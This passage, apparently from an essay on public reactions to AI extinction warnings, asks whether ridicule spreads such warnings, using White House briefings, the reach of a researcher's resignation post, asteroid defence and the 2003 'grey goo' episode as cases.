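Some advocates think ridicule helps them because it spreads the message. Doocy's question introduced Yudkowsky's prediction to people who do not read *Time*. Two months later, when reporters asked Jean-Pierre about the extinction statement, she answered without laughing that AI was one of the most powerful technologies of the time and that its risks had to be reduced before people could seize its opportunities.

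The dates are compatible with this theory, but they better support a simpler explanation, that the response depended on who gave the warning and what they asked for. Between the two briefings, Hinton left Google to warn about AI, and the heads of the leading companies signed the statement. At the second briefing, Jean-Pierre was answering a question about them. The statement also asked for much less than the *Time* article, which proposed a shutdown that no government has adopted.

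Most of the spread of Coxon's post came too early for mocking articles to have caused it. Amuse on X counts more than 123 million views in the first 24 hours and about 170 million after a week, so at most 28% of that total came after the first day. Townhall's early attack, *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (Bolt, 2026), appeared on 10 September, after that first day, and PJ Media's followed on 11 September. Hostile posts on X may have spread the message sooner, but nobody has separated them from friendly ones.

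Asteroid defence is an encouraging precedent for people who warn about extinction. In the early 1990s, astronomers who wanted to search for dangerous asteroids complained of a "giggle factor". In July 1994, fragments of a comet hit Jupiter and left scars, some larger than Earth. In 1998, NASA committed to finding 90% of near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide within ten years. But Congress had already asked for studies of the danger in 1990, so some officials were interested while others still laughed at it. The comet probably did far more than the jokes to persuade the rest, and telescopes were a cheap remedy that no powerful industry opposed.

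In 2003, British newspapers reported that Prince Charles was worried about "grey goo", the idea that tiny self-copying machines could consume all life on Earth. Many commentators ridiculed him, but that June the government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study nanotechnology. In their July 2004 report, they recommended closer regulation of manufactured nanoparticles because some might be toxic, but found no evidence that self-copying machines would be possible in the foreseeable future.
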